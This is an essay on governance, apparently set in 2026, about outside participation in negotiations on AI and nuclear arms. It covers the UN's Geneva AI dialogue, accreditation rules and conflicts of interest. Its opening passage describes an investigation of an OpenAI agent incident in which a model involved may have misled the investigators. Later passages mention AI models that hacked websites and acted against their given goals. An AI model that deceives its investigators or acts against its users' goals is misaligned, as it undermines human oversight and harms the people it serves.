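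Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms in detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke at length with nine of its researchers. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the investigation covered seven questions. Its scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation, which are the subjects the public might reasonably have most wanted answers on.

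Outside evaluators have to trust a company's choice of evidence unless they can check whether it is complete. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 records of what individual agents did. They pointed out that these were incomplete, and on the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 records, including some they already had. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages the agents had sent and looked for the source of each in the records. They concluded that the records covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant messages, and they revised their report substantially.

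The investigators had too little time to read everything themselves and relied heavily on AI agents, which made errors that the investigators sometimes missed for a while. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers too. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires being able to run every model involved and search the training data.

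OpenAI could redact any information that wasn't already public, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than a hundred. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the text. Readers therefore know roughly how much the redactions matter.

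METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. Wijk and colleagues also admit that METR needs good relations with companies. They worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and their openness about the pressure is reassuring. But any evaluator who works by invitation will feel the same pressure, and some won't disclose it.

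### When secrecy protects a position

People can use secrecy to avoid losing an argument, a contract or a job, as well as to keep dangerous information from an enemy. No single sign proves that they are using it to protect themselves, but several together should make negotiators suspicious.

- People who need the information and can be trusted with it still can't see it. The Joint Chiefs were in this position under Groves.
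- The owner withholds its conclusions as well as its methods. An intelligence service can usually say how soon a rival might have a weapon, and how sure it is, without naming its sources.
- The supposed enemy already knows. One report by the Joint Chiefs warned that it could be dangerous to impress the horrors of atomic war on people in democracies while people in police states remained unaware of them. Soviet leaders knew what the bomb could do, so this secrecy would mainly have kept Western voters from objecting.
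- Favourable facts come out while unfavourable ones of the same kind stay secret.
- Nobody can say what harm disclosure would cause, when the secrecy will end or who could overrule it.

Excessive secrecy can also come from caution. Biggs argues that officials who see openness and security as opposites tend to treat any openness as a gap to close. He offers little quantitative evidence for this, but his argument is a reason for negotiators not to assume bad faith. They can ask the information's owner what harm disclosing each item would cause, and let an independent reviewer with full access decide whether the answer is convincing.

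Anthropic does fairly well on these tests in how it shared information about the speed of its research. It let METR see sensitive data and publish its overall conclusion, and it gave reasons for the redactions. OpenAI's control over whom Apollo Research may interview is harder to defend, because the list may leave out an engineer who knows about a serious problem. OpenAI may want to save staff time or keep unrelated projects confidential, but it could do both by letting Apollo choose whom to interview and ruling out particular topics.

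## Choosing representatives and running the meeting

Whoever picks a group's representatives influences what everyone else hears. OpenAI, for example, decides which of its engineers Apollo Research may interview. Organisers of larger meetings face the same problem, so they need to settle who picks the representatives before they deal with admission, conflicts of interest, travel and the timetable.

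### Who speaks for a group

The easiest method is to let people put themselves forward. Before its dialogue on AI in Geneva in July 2026, the UN invited governments, organisations and individuals to send written submissions, and received more than 1,500. According to IT-Online, a South African news site, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Asking only governments would have given the organisers a misleading idea of what participants wanted.

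But self-selection favours people who write well in a UN language, whose employers pay them to do it, and who like the process. IT-Online describes continuing the dialogue as an area of consensus because more than 500 submissions, about a third of the total, asked for it. Anyone who thought the dialogue pointless had little reason to write.

Groups can also elect their representatives. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria pays for treatment in poorer countries. People affected by the three diseases choose who fills one of the twenty voting seats on its board. An elected representative can say whom she speaks for, and those people can replace her. This makes election the best method for exposed populations that already have an organisation, as the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki do. People whom an AI system might one day harm have no membership list, so nobody could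 hold an election among them. Small networks also tend to elect the same few well-connected people.

The International Labour Organization combines election with choice by governments. Each government nominates its country's worker and employer delegates, but must do so in agreement with the most representative unions and employers' associations. In 1921 the Dutch government passed over the country's largest union federation and agreed on a delegate with three smaller ones, which together had more members than it did. The largest federation objected, but in 1922 the Permanent Court of International Justice sided with the government in its first advisory opinion. Asking "the AI industry" for a delegate will cause the same dispute unless the rules specify beforehand whether to count companies, customers or computing power.

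An open call can find people the organisers have never heard of. The UN used one to fill its scientific panel on AI. It also advertised for co-chairs for the thematic sessions in Geneva, asking governments to nominate ministers or people of similar standing and other groups to nominate senior representatives. Requiring seniority made it easier to run a session chaired by a minister, but ruled out most people who do routine work on AI systems. Linda Bonyo, a Kenyan lawyer who co-chaired the session on human rights, reported afterwards that nobody in it had spoken for AI workers, such as those who label data (United Nations, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, automatic transcript of the second day).

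Finally, the host can choose the participants itself. This is quick, and a careful host can produce a balance that no open process would. The keynote speakers on the second afternoon in Geneva were the president of Iceland, the president of Microsoft and a director of the Association for Progressive Communications, a campaign network. A less careful host invites famous people and friends. Outsiders cannot tell whether the host chose carefully unless it publishes its reasons.

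An organiser should use different methods for different groups. Scientists can apply through an open call, because a panel can compare their work. Campaigners and exposed populations should choose their own speakers wherever they have an organisation that can do so. The host should then invite people to fill the remaining gaps, and state which gap each person fills.

### Getting in

Governments can use accreditation, the procedure for admitting non-state actors, to keep a group out regardless of who chose its representative. At the UN, the most useful credential is consultative status with the Economic and Social Council. A committee of 19 governments examines each application and makes a recommendation to the Council, which decides. Large international groups can get general status, which lets them propose agenda items, speak and submit papers. Groups with narrower expertise can get special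 status, which lets them speak and submit shorter papers. Groups in a third category, the roster, contribute when the UN asks them to.

The committee usually works by consensus, so one government can delay an application by asking more questions at every session. The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, waited about fifteen years while India questioned it, until the Council admitted it by a vote in December 2022. A group that may want to attend a meeting on AI or nuclear weapons in a few years should therefore apply now.

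The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention approve a new list of outside organisations for each conference, under Rule 33 of their procedure. For the first review conference, they approved 22 non-governmental organisations and a separate list of industry representatives, according to the OPCW's *Attendance of Non-Governmental Organisations and Industry Representatives* (2003). Eight of the 22 had attended earlier sessions, and three worked on behalf of victims of chemical weapons. The 22 also included Havells India, a maker of electrical goods, so the parties evidently didn't require non-governmental organisations to have much independence from business.

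The organisations on the lists could attend open plenary meetings, leave leaflets at set places outside the conference rooms and read official documents, but not drafts. A chemist who could have spotted a mistake in a draft would have had to get a copy from a friendly delegation. The decision names only the organisations that the states approved, so outsiders can't tell from it how many were turned away. States have blocked some applicants from later conferences of the treaty. A list of refusals that named the objecting government in each case would let outsiders see whether the refusals followed a pattern.

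Under the strictest common procedure, a single state can exclude an applicant. The UN's working group on cybersecurity, which met from 2021 to 2025, let groups with consultative status attend if they asked. It circulated the names of all other applicants to member states, and one objection kept an applicant out. The objecting government could give the chair its reasons but didn't have to. Before the July 2022 session, Russia blocked 27 applicants and Ukraine blocked five Russian ones.

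One argument for this rule is that governments sometimes set up supposedly independent groups to repeat their own positions, and a rival may be the first to recognise one. Ukraine, which Russia had invaded five months earlier, could reasonably suspect Russian organisations. But the rule is most useful to a government that expects criticism. It also gives admitted organisations that must apply again the next year a reason to avoid offending any state at the meeting.

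A better rule would require states to object in writing, make their objections public, and let a majority of states overrule them, as the Economic and Social Council did for the Dalit network. States that insist on consensus will probably refuse this. If they do, the organiser can hold an open meeting outside the formal session, as the chair of the cybersecurity group did, though delegates may skip it. A state can still object to observers after the list is agreed, as Russia did in November 2026, when its objection stopped the conference on autonomous weapons on the first morning.

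### Conflicts of interest

Disclosure is the mildest way to deal with a conflict of interest. The OPCW's 2003 list for the chemical treaty describes where each organisation got its money. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute relied on the Swedish parliament, and the funders of VERTIC, a British group that studies verification, included the British foreign and defence ministries. This funding doesn't make their research wrong, but a delegate from a country that distrusts Britain would want to know who funds VERTIC. The list leaves the membership of one Iranian victims' society blank, and an organiser should ask about gaps like this before the meeting.

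Disclosure doesn't remove a conflict of interest, and it helps only if someone examines the answers. Since 2023 the UN's climate conferences have asked participants to declare their affiliation. Campaigners counted more than 2,400 people with ties to fossil fuel companies on the participant list for that year's conference in Dubai. Many were in national delegations, which the rules for admitting non-state actors don't cover. Organisers should therefore ask government advisers the same questions as everyone else.

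Recusal means that a person with an interest in a decision takes no part in it. This suits expert bodies, where an engineer may have a stake in one question out of twenty, but not a meeting about a single rule that would affect her employer, because she would have to miss the whole meeting.

Funding rules address conflicts of interest that the organisers create. If a developer pays for the venue or some campaigners' flights, the organisers and those campaigners have a reason to avoid offending it. A common fund is safer. Companies can pay into it, but someone else decides who gets the money and publishes a list of the recipients.

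The most severe rule is exclusion, and its best-known use is in the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, in force since 2005. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Guidelines adopted in 2008 state that these interests conflict irreconcilably with public health. They advise governments to meet tobacco companies only when regulation requires it, to hold those meetings openly, and to keep industry representatives off their delegations. Governments had good reason to doubt anything cigarette companies offered, because the companies had spent decades disputing evidence they knew was sound. Governments also didn't need the companies' help to raise taxes or ban advertising.

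Excluding an industry is harder when a government owns it. China's delegations have included officials from its state tobacco monopoly, which makes more cigarettes than any private company. A similar rule for AI would have to cover governments that own shares in developers.

The ozone treaty of 1987 took nearly the opposite approach. Its Technology and Economic Assessment Panel and several specialised committees under it advise governments on how to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Many members work for companies that make or use those chemicals. They serve as individuals, declare their interests and step aside where necessary, and governments make the decisions. Edward Parson, who studied the negotiations, gave these panels much of the credit for how quickly governments tightened the treaty. For example, electronics companies had used one of the chemicals to clean circuit boards,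 and their engineers found that they could use water instead or avoid the need for cleaning.

The ozone panels worked well partly because their members' interests differed. Companies that used a chemical wanted a substitute, while those that made it might want to keep selling it, and engineers from rival firms could tell when someone exaggerated a difficulty. The panels had more trouble with methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers applied to soil. Governments had agreed to phase it out but allowed exemptions, and experts disagreed sharply about how much farmers still needed. By then the experts were advising on who could go on using the chemical as well as how to replace it, and companies and farmers stood to gain or lose directly from their advice.

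Each model therefore fits a different kind of task. The table applies them to the hypothetical limit on AI training runs.

| Task | What developers may do | Closer model |
|---|---|---|
| Decide how strict the limit is | Send written evidence, which the negotiators publish | Tobacco |
| Work out how to measure computation | Provide engineers for a panel that includes rivals and outside scientists | Ozone |
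| Advise on exemptions | Answer the panel's questions, with no employee of an applicant or its rivals on the panel | Ozone, with strict recusal |
| Judge whether a developer broke the limit | Present its own case | Tobacco |

The table gives developers a smaller role than chemical companies had in Geneva, where the companies advised on thresholds as well as procedures. This is reasonable because the companies no longer made the weapons that the treaty banned, whereas a limit on training would restrict the developers' main product.

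### Visas, travel and language

People who have met every condition for admission may still be unable to attend because of visa delays. The United Nations (2026) invited organisations to the Geneva dialogue in a letter dated 20 May, 47 days before the opening. Participants from the European Union needed no visa. For those who did, Switzerland applies the common rules of Europe's Schengen area, under which a consulate normally decides within 15 days but may take 45. An applicant who received the letter on 20 May and had a visa appointment the next morning might not have learned the result until the day before the meeting.

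Bonyo told the closing session that visa refusals had kept out several people, including an AI worker she named. She also said that the average African participant had spent €2,500 to get there, about twelve times the €200 that some others had spent. She gave no source for these figures. The UN could check both claims by asking participants what they paid and recording who withdrew because of visa problems.

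The UN provided interpretation in six languages in the plenary hall, which helps people who speak one of the six but is less help to someone who has to study a long report in a second language before the meeting. Having enough staff matters as much. The organisers' plan had two thematic sessions running at the same time each day, so a one-person delegation had to miss half of them, while a large company could send someone to each.

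Some of these problems cost little to fix. Organisers can send invitations four months ahead, give the host government a list of expected attendees, and let speakers who can't get a visa speak by video. Money for travel is harder to find. But at Bonyo's figure, paying for fifty people would cost €125,000, which is little compared with the cost of a two-day conference for several thousand.

### Two days in Geneva

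The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held on 6 and 7 July 2026, had most of these problems. The General Assembly had created it by consensus in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, an international law journal's blog. Governments and "all relevant stakeholders" were to discuss cooperation on civilian AI and share what they had learned, but they had no mandate to negotiate rules. The Assembly decided that the dialogue would meet once a year for up to two days, alongside other UN meetings in Geneva or New York, according to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

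At the close, one of the two co-chairs, the Estonian ambassador Rein Tammsaar, said that more than 4,200 people had registered, from 1,800 organisations and nearly 170 states, but fewer seem to have attended. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the co-chairs' official summary counts more than 3,000 participants, 163 national delegations and over 1,000 other organisations. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives a lower figure of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, which is still too many for everyone to speak.

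If each of 170 states speaks for three minutes, the statements take eight and a half hours, without pauses between speakers. The organisers' early timetable, in the United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue*, had 14 hours of meetings over the two days, so a full round of national statements would have left five and a half. The opening, the closing and the scientific panel's report needed two of those hours. That would have left three and a half hours for everything else, including thematic discussions that were planned to take four.

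If the organisers had dropped the thematic discussions and given all three and a half hours to companies, scientists, campaigners and others, 70 of the more than 1,000 organisations could have spoken for three minutes each. Hearing all of them would have taken at least 50 hours.

The organisers did not schedule enough time to hear every state. The draft timetable set aside two and a half hours for national statements. The final one set aside three and a half, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* and the programme for the second day. That is enough for 70 statements of three minutes, or about two states in five. While governments gained this hour, the plenary sessions they shared with other participants shrank from four hours to two and a half. The co-chairs may have had little choice, since governments had created the dialogue and many had sent ministers.

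The chairs enforced the time limits strictly. Heads of state and speakers for groups of countries got five minutes and everyone else got three, after which the microphone switched off automatically, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the first day. The chair interrupted Kenya's minister mid-sentence to thank him while he was explaining what the dialogue should be for. States that the chairs hadn't reached by lunch kept their place in the queue for the second afternoon, and any state could email its statement. This was fair, but since states could submit their statements in writing, it is unclear why so many had to read them aloud.

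EJIL: Talk! remarks that dialogues "are not concurrent monologues", but the format made monologues hard to avoid, because a minister with three minutes and a prepared text can't respond to the previous speaker.

Other participants had their first turn early in the afternoon of the first day, in a one-hour session that was extended by fifteen minutes. The organisers took comments from the floor before the panel discussion, which is the right order because a panel that starts first usually overruns. The first speaker, Luisa Franco Machado, who runs a youth group, asked everyone aged 30 or under to stand up and counted perhaps 10 or 15. The next complained that local governments had no part in the discussion, although they use AI every day. Both had noticed that a group was missing by looking around the hall. The organisers could have learned this earlier from the registration forms, but the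 United Nations registration page sorted people into government, private sector, academia and "others", and these categories are too broad to show who is absent.

The thematic sessions gave people more time to speak. In the one on unequal access to AI, 43 people spoke in about three hours, a little over four minutes each. Each session had a government and a non-government co-chair, which dealt with a conflict of interest in the session on AI's opportunities. One of its co-chairs had co-founded an AI company, Yellow.ai, but he reported on the session jointly with Gabon's digital minister.

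In the last plenary, the chairs called speakers from a single list that alternated between governments and others. Nine people spoke, five of them for governments. The session was one of the shortest of the dialogue and the most equal between governments and others.

### New York in May 2027

The second dialogue is due on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, alongside a UN forum on science and technology, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The UN's digital office will take over the organising from the two agencies that ran the first. The first co-chairs only had to summarise what people had said, which took 18 pages. The new co-chairs will have a harder job, because they are supposed to work towards common understandings on the most important subjects.

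Holding the meeting in the United States may cause more trouble than the timetable. Under its agreement with the UN, the country must let in government delegates, representatives of groups with consultative status and others the UN invites on official business. It hasn't always done so. In 2025, for example, it refused visas to the Palestinian president and his delegation ahead of the General Assembly. It also voted against the UN's AI panel, so it may not hurry visa applications for a UN meeting on AI. If the UN sends invitations by the end of January, participants will have about three months to get a visa, twice as long as they had for Geneva.

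Governments will have to spend less time on speeches to agree on anything in two days, and joint statements by groups of countries would help. The 134 members of the Group of 77 and China, the main alliance of developing countries, would need six hours and 42 minutes to speak separately, but only five minutes for a joint statement. However, a joint statement can hide disagreement. In Geneva, the group's statement didn't mention human rights, while Uruguay, one of its members, called in its own statement for AI to respect international human rights law. Members should therefore be able to publish a written reservation.

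With the same 14 hours, the organisers could keep two for the ceremonies and the scientific panel, allow two for 24 statements by groups of countries, and give six to thematic discussions. That leaves four hours to discuss a draft text that the co-chairs have circulated beforehand, which is enough for 80 three-minute comments. Governments could have 40 of these, while scientists, companies, campaigners and exposed populations could have ten each and choose their own speakers. Presidents and ministers would lose their individual speeches, so some might stay at home. They could send written statements, which the UN already publishes.

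Participants at a follow-up meeting in Geneva wanted to know more about how the organisers set the agenda and used submissions, according to the Global Network Initiative. The new co-chairs could answer them by publishing the draft text, the method for choosing speakers and the names of those who applied to speak but didn't get a turn. They should do this by March, while there is still time to object.

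## Telling whether participation changed anything

Outsiders may not change what governments decide, even when the speakers are well chosen and the timetable is fair. Participation can have four kinds of result, any of which can occur without the others.

| Result | What to measure | Why the measurement may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Who came, who spoke and for how long | A crowded meeting can look influential |
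| Influence | How drafts and the final text changed after a group made its requests | Governments may have wanted the same changes |
| Acceptance by the public | How support differs between people who hear different accounts of the process | People may approve of outsiders' presence without knowing whether anyone listened to them |
| Reduced danger | Weapons destroyed, incidents reported, violations that inspectors find | Catastrophes are too rare to count |

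Attendance is the easiest thing to measure but the least informative for an evaluator. The World Bank included civil society organisations in 21 percent of its projects in 1990 and in 81 percent in 2009, according to Tallberg and colleagues. The bank had clearly changed its practice, but a group that redesigned a project counts the same in these figures as one that attended a single meeting about it.

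Reduced danger is the most important result and the hardest to measure. Suppose a treaty would cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent if it worked. The chance of twenty years without a catastrophe would be about 90 percent if the treaty worked and 82 percent if it did nothing. Someone who initially gave the treaty a 50 percent chance of working should raise that to only about 53 percent after twenty years without a catastrophe.

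Evaluators have to measure things that ought to make a catastrophe less likely, such as the number of warheads dismantled or the share of staged violations that inspectors detect. They also have to show that outsiders contributed. If scientists designed an inspection method, for instance, a trial could compare a team using it with a team using the old one.

Tallberg and colleagues cite many studies in which participation helped international organisations solve problems, and one dissenting study, by Alexander Cooley and James Ron. Cooley and Ron found that aid groups competing for short contracts had reason to keep quiet about problems that might lose them the next contract. METR described a similar pressure when it investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's invitation.

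### What outside groups report

Much of the evidence on influence comes from asking the participants. *Does Transnational Actor Participation Affect Global Politics?*, by Agné, Dellmuth and colleagues, describes a phone survey of groups active in the UN system and web surveys of groups active at the Council of Europe, the Organization of American States, the African Union and the OECD. The aim was to find out whether participation affected the groups' influence, trust among participants, and the organisations' democratic quality and ability to solve problems.

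In a survey published in 2015, Hans Agné, Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg found that groups with more involvement in an international organisation did not consider it more democratic than groups with less. Supporters of "stakeholder democracy" would expect the more involved groups to consider it more democratic, because in their view an organisation becomes more legitimate when it involves groups that speak for the people its decisions affect.

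This result is a problem for anyone who defends participation on grounds of legitimacy, but it isn't conclusive. The researchers compared different groups at a single point in time and did not assign involvement at random. The most critical groups may have tried hardest to get in, which would hide a real improvement in their opinion. Groups that take part may also learn how little they can change. The all-affected principle doesn't depend on such results.

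Tallberg, Dellmuth, Agné and Andreas Duit then studied what makes campaign groups influential. They used survey answers from more than 400 non-governmental organisations involved in five international organisations, and interviewed officials. They explained influence as an exchange between officials, who need information, and groups, which want access. Groups that supplied information and had access reported more influence. The researchers found much less support for the idea that influence comes from money, international networks or stirring up public opinion.

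The study's main weakness is that the groups judged their own influence. A campaign group may overstate its influence to impress donors, and even an honest one may not know why a delegate changed her mind. Officials may also give better access to groups that are already influential, so causation could run the other way. Still, the study adds to the earlier findings on access. Governments may not admit outsiders for their expertise, but groups that get in can apparently gain influence by offering it.

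### What the public thinks

Researchers can avoid the problem of self-selection with survey experiments. They give randomly chosen people different descriptions of the same process, so any difference in support should come from the description. Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer did this in 2013 for global climate governance, varying how much civil society involvement they described. Tallberg and colleagues summarise the result as a positive effect on public support.

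The public and the participating groups seem to react differently to civil society's inclusion, possibly because respondents in an experiment assume that participation is meaningful, whereas the groups know from experience how much it matters. If so, a government could gain public support from token inclusion. Experimenters could test this by telling some respondents that governments had rejected every proposal the groups made.

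In a later experiment, in 2019, Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Tallberg surveyed people in four countries about international organisations dealing with economics, security and climate. They varied the descriptions of how each organisation made decisions and how well it performed. Both affected how legitimate people thought the organisation was, so the public cares about more than results. More of the qualities they tested made a difference in economics than in security, and the fewest did in climate.

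Most experiments on AI and nuclear weapons have not tested whether admitting campaigners or companies to negotiations would make an agreement more popular. Soenke Ehret tested support for regulating AI in Germany, Britain, India, Chile and China, but he varied the economic and ethical features of the AI systems, not who wrote the rules. Stephen Herzog, Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Gibbons tested how criticism of the nuclear ban treaty affected American support for it, not whether support depended on who negotiated it.

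A survey experiment could test whether participation changes support for a limit on AI training. It would describe the same limit to everyone but tell different respondents that governments wrote it alone, with scientists, with campaigners or with AI companies. It should also vary whether respondents are told that inspections had caught a violation. The companies' involvement might well reduce support, and a single category of "civil society involvement" would hide that.

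### How far the findings apply to security

These studies are useful as a source of ideas to test, but none of them gives a number that a negotiator could apply to a treaty on weapons or advanced AI.

The idea that companies and campaign groups trade information for access probably applies best to verification, because inspectors depend on what companies know. It applies less well to arsenals, because a campaign group rarely knows more about a country's warheads than its defence ministry, and the ministry can't show the group the secret papers that would help it give better advice.

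Influence over a treaty's text may also matter less in security than in environmental policy. A stronger clause in an environmental agreement can do some good even if one large country ignores it, but a stronger clause in an arms treaty may do nothing if the state it was meant to restrain doesn't join, as the nuclear-armed states have not joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Studies of environmental bodies could therefore be right that campaigners change texts and still be a poor guide to how much danger campaigners can remove.

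Public opinion may also be less stable on arms control than on climate. Most people can consider climate talks without urgency, but support for an arms treaty can fall quickly when a neighbouring country invades another. Of these studies, the experiment by Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg comes closest to testing whether the public cares about procedure in security matters, and its results are encouraging. But its respondents were judging organisations in a survey, which is different from accepting a limit on their own country's weapons.

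### Tracing influence through documents

An evaluator who distrusts what participants report can look for their influence in the documents:

1. List each group's requests from its submissions before reading the final text. Otherwise it is tempting to remember only the requests that succeeded.
2. Compare successive drafts to find when each relevant clause changed.
3. Check who else wanted the change, especially governments with a vote.
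4. Ask whether the change would have come anyway, for example because governments had accepted the same words in an earlier agreement.
5. Look for evidence of the cause, such as minutes, distinctive wording or the recollections of a delegate who opposed the change.

Heike Klüver automated much of the comparison in a study of lobbying on dozens of European Commission proposals. A computer program used the words in each document to place interest groups, the Commission's draft and the final proposal on a common scale. Klüver counted a group as successful if the final proposal was closer to its position than the draft had been. If the group was at 8, the draft at 3 and the final proposal at 5, the distance had fallen from 5 to 3. Klüver found that a group's success depended less on its own strength than on the combined strength of all the groups on its side, including their information, public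 support and economic power.

This method can handle thousands of documents, but it shows who got what they wanted, not who caused the outcome. It also suits long policy papers better than treaties, where a few words can decide what a government must do. Negotiators deleted a few words from the nuclear ban treaty's clause on helping victims, a change that would barely affect a program's word counts. Someone reading the drafts would notice the deletion and could then check whether governments had asked for it before campaigners did.

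Comparing drafts can't reveal influence that came before the first one. If a company persuades a ministry to leave a clause out from the start, the company will seem to have had no effect. Michele Betsill and Elisabeth Corell, who studied campaigners in environmental negotiations, therefore looked at how groups affected the agenda and delegates' positions as well as the text. Evaluators should also ask officials whom they met before drafting began.

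### The Geneva submissions and the summary

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a good case to practise on because the organisers asked for people's priorities beforehand and published a summary afterwards. The South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that the co-chairs requested contributions in a letter of 18 March 2026. The official press release, ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), reports that governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

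This split may be smaller than it sounds. Respondents could tick up to four of seven themes on the form but did not rank them, so "first" probably means the theme that most members of a group ticked. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, ticked both safety and capacity-building. Many governments may have done the same, but ITU gave no counts by group.

Groups that ticked the same theme could also want different things. CCIA suggested grouping safety, human rights and transparency as one of three broad subjects. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition of campaign groups, chose safety, citing growing evidence of AI harms and criticising reliance on voluntary measures.

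The summary came out on 8 September. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a web page by the UN's digital office (ODET), lists the four areas in which the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence". The table compares the order of these areas with two earlier lists, the resolution's themes (taken from the submission form) and the agenda's themes (taken from the session titles).

| Place | Resolution, August 2025 | Agenda, by late May 2026 | Areas of convergence, September 2026 |
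|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Opportunities and implications | Opportunities and implications, including the need to build capacity |
| 2 | Capacity-building | AI divides and capacity-building | Divides in computing power, skills and other capacity |
| 3 | Social, economic and other implications | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and interoperability | Human rights, particularly the protection of children |
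| 4 | Interoperability | Human rights, transparency and human oversight | International cooperation and interoperable approaches |
| 5 | Human rights | | |
| 6 | Transparency and human oversight | | |
| 7 | Open-source software, data and models | | |

The co-chairs' order is closer to the governments'. Capacity appears in the first two of the four areas. Safety doesn't have an area of its own, and the word "safety" doesn't appear in any of the four, though the co-chairs do mention risks and harms to children.

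This is reasonable evidence that the groups that wanted safety first didn't determine the order, but not that governments overruled them when the co-chairs wrote the summary. The first two areas follow the first two items on the agenda, where safety had already fallen to third from first on the resolution's list. The UN had published the agenda's themes before 28 May, the deadline for applying to co-chair a session, so the change came at most ten weeks after the co-chairs' letter. It may have had nothing to do with the submissions. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Advancing transregional partnerships in challenging times*, the co-chairs said member states had welcomed a first draft of the themes and structure, and they mentioned written contributions only as a possibility. So governments had apparently commented on a draft before most outsiders sent anything in.

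The co-chairs were also listing points of agreement, not priorities, so safety could be missing because everyone considered it urgent but disagreed about what to do. The government statements partly support this reading. EJIL: Talk! found that they contained very little on where countries might deal with AI's risks to peace or security, whereas universal access to AI was a recurring theme that fitted the UN's work on development. The organisers had also planned for the United Nations sessions in Geneva to supply ideas for the summary, so the co-chairs weren't just tallying the submissions.

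Specific requests are a better test than broad themes. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) sets out what five civil society coalitions asked for on 31 July. They wanted the co-chairs' summary to make precaution the baseline for developing AI, and to call for bans or moratoria on uses such as social scoring and systems that meaningfully help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Neither request appears among the four areas. "Red lines" did not become a point of agreement even though, according to IISD, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had also named them as one of his four priorities at the dialogue.

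The coalitions did better on human rights, which the co-chairs say "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle". But human rights were already in the resolution almost a year before the coalitions published their report, and on the agenda two months before. This evidence therefore doesn't show that the coalitions got human rights included, although campaigners may have helped to put them in the resolution.

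CCIA asked for human rights and transparency to be grouped with safety, but the organisers kept safety separate. One association's failed request doesn't prove that companies had little influence, since they could also speak to governments privately.

Child protection shows why it is important to check for other possible sources of an idea. The Center on International Cooperation noticed how prominent the subject was in the summary. The coalitions had mentioned children mainly in connection with education. But advanced economies had agreed on child safety measures at the French-led G7 summit, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Governments could have carried the subject from that summit to Geneva, or both meetings could have responded to the same public concern.

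The UN turned to safety later in the year, and the Hugging Face attack explains the timing better than the submissions do, because it happened after them. On 23 November the UN held a special summit on AI safety with Barbados, where Guterres called for an international framework with independent oversight, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). In an interview with Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, attributed the summit to rising concern about AI models that had hacked into websites and acted against the goals people gave them. He added that 135 countries mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in September, up from close to 50 the year before.

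Guterres also wanted countries to be better able to test AI safety in their own conditions, which concerns both safety and capacity. A government that selected capacity-building in the spring may have wanted the same thing.

Researchers could learn more by sorting specific proposals into those made only by governments, only by outsiders, and by both. If any proposals made only by outsiders reached the summary, that would be fairly strong evidence of influence. If proposals made by both groups succeeded more often than those made only by governments, outsiders may have helped, although popular ideas would attract support from both groups anyway. The second dialogue should be easier to study if its co-chairs circulate drafts.

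### Warning signs

None of these signs proves that participation was a formality, but an evaluator who finds several should ask the organisers to explain them.

- The organisers ask for comments after governments have settled the text, or so late that nobody could change it.
- Nobody gives reasons for rejecting a proposal.
- The changes between drafts all favour one group, particularly one that also met officials privately.
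- The organisers cite the number of participants when someone asks what participants changed.
- Every proposal that succeeded was one that a powerful government had already made.
- Outsiders' concerns appear in the introduction to an agreement but not in the clauses that tell governments what to do.
- The organisers publish the priorities of whole groups without the counts or submissions behind them.
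- The only evidence of a group's influence comes from the group itself or from the organisers who invited it.
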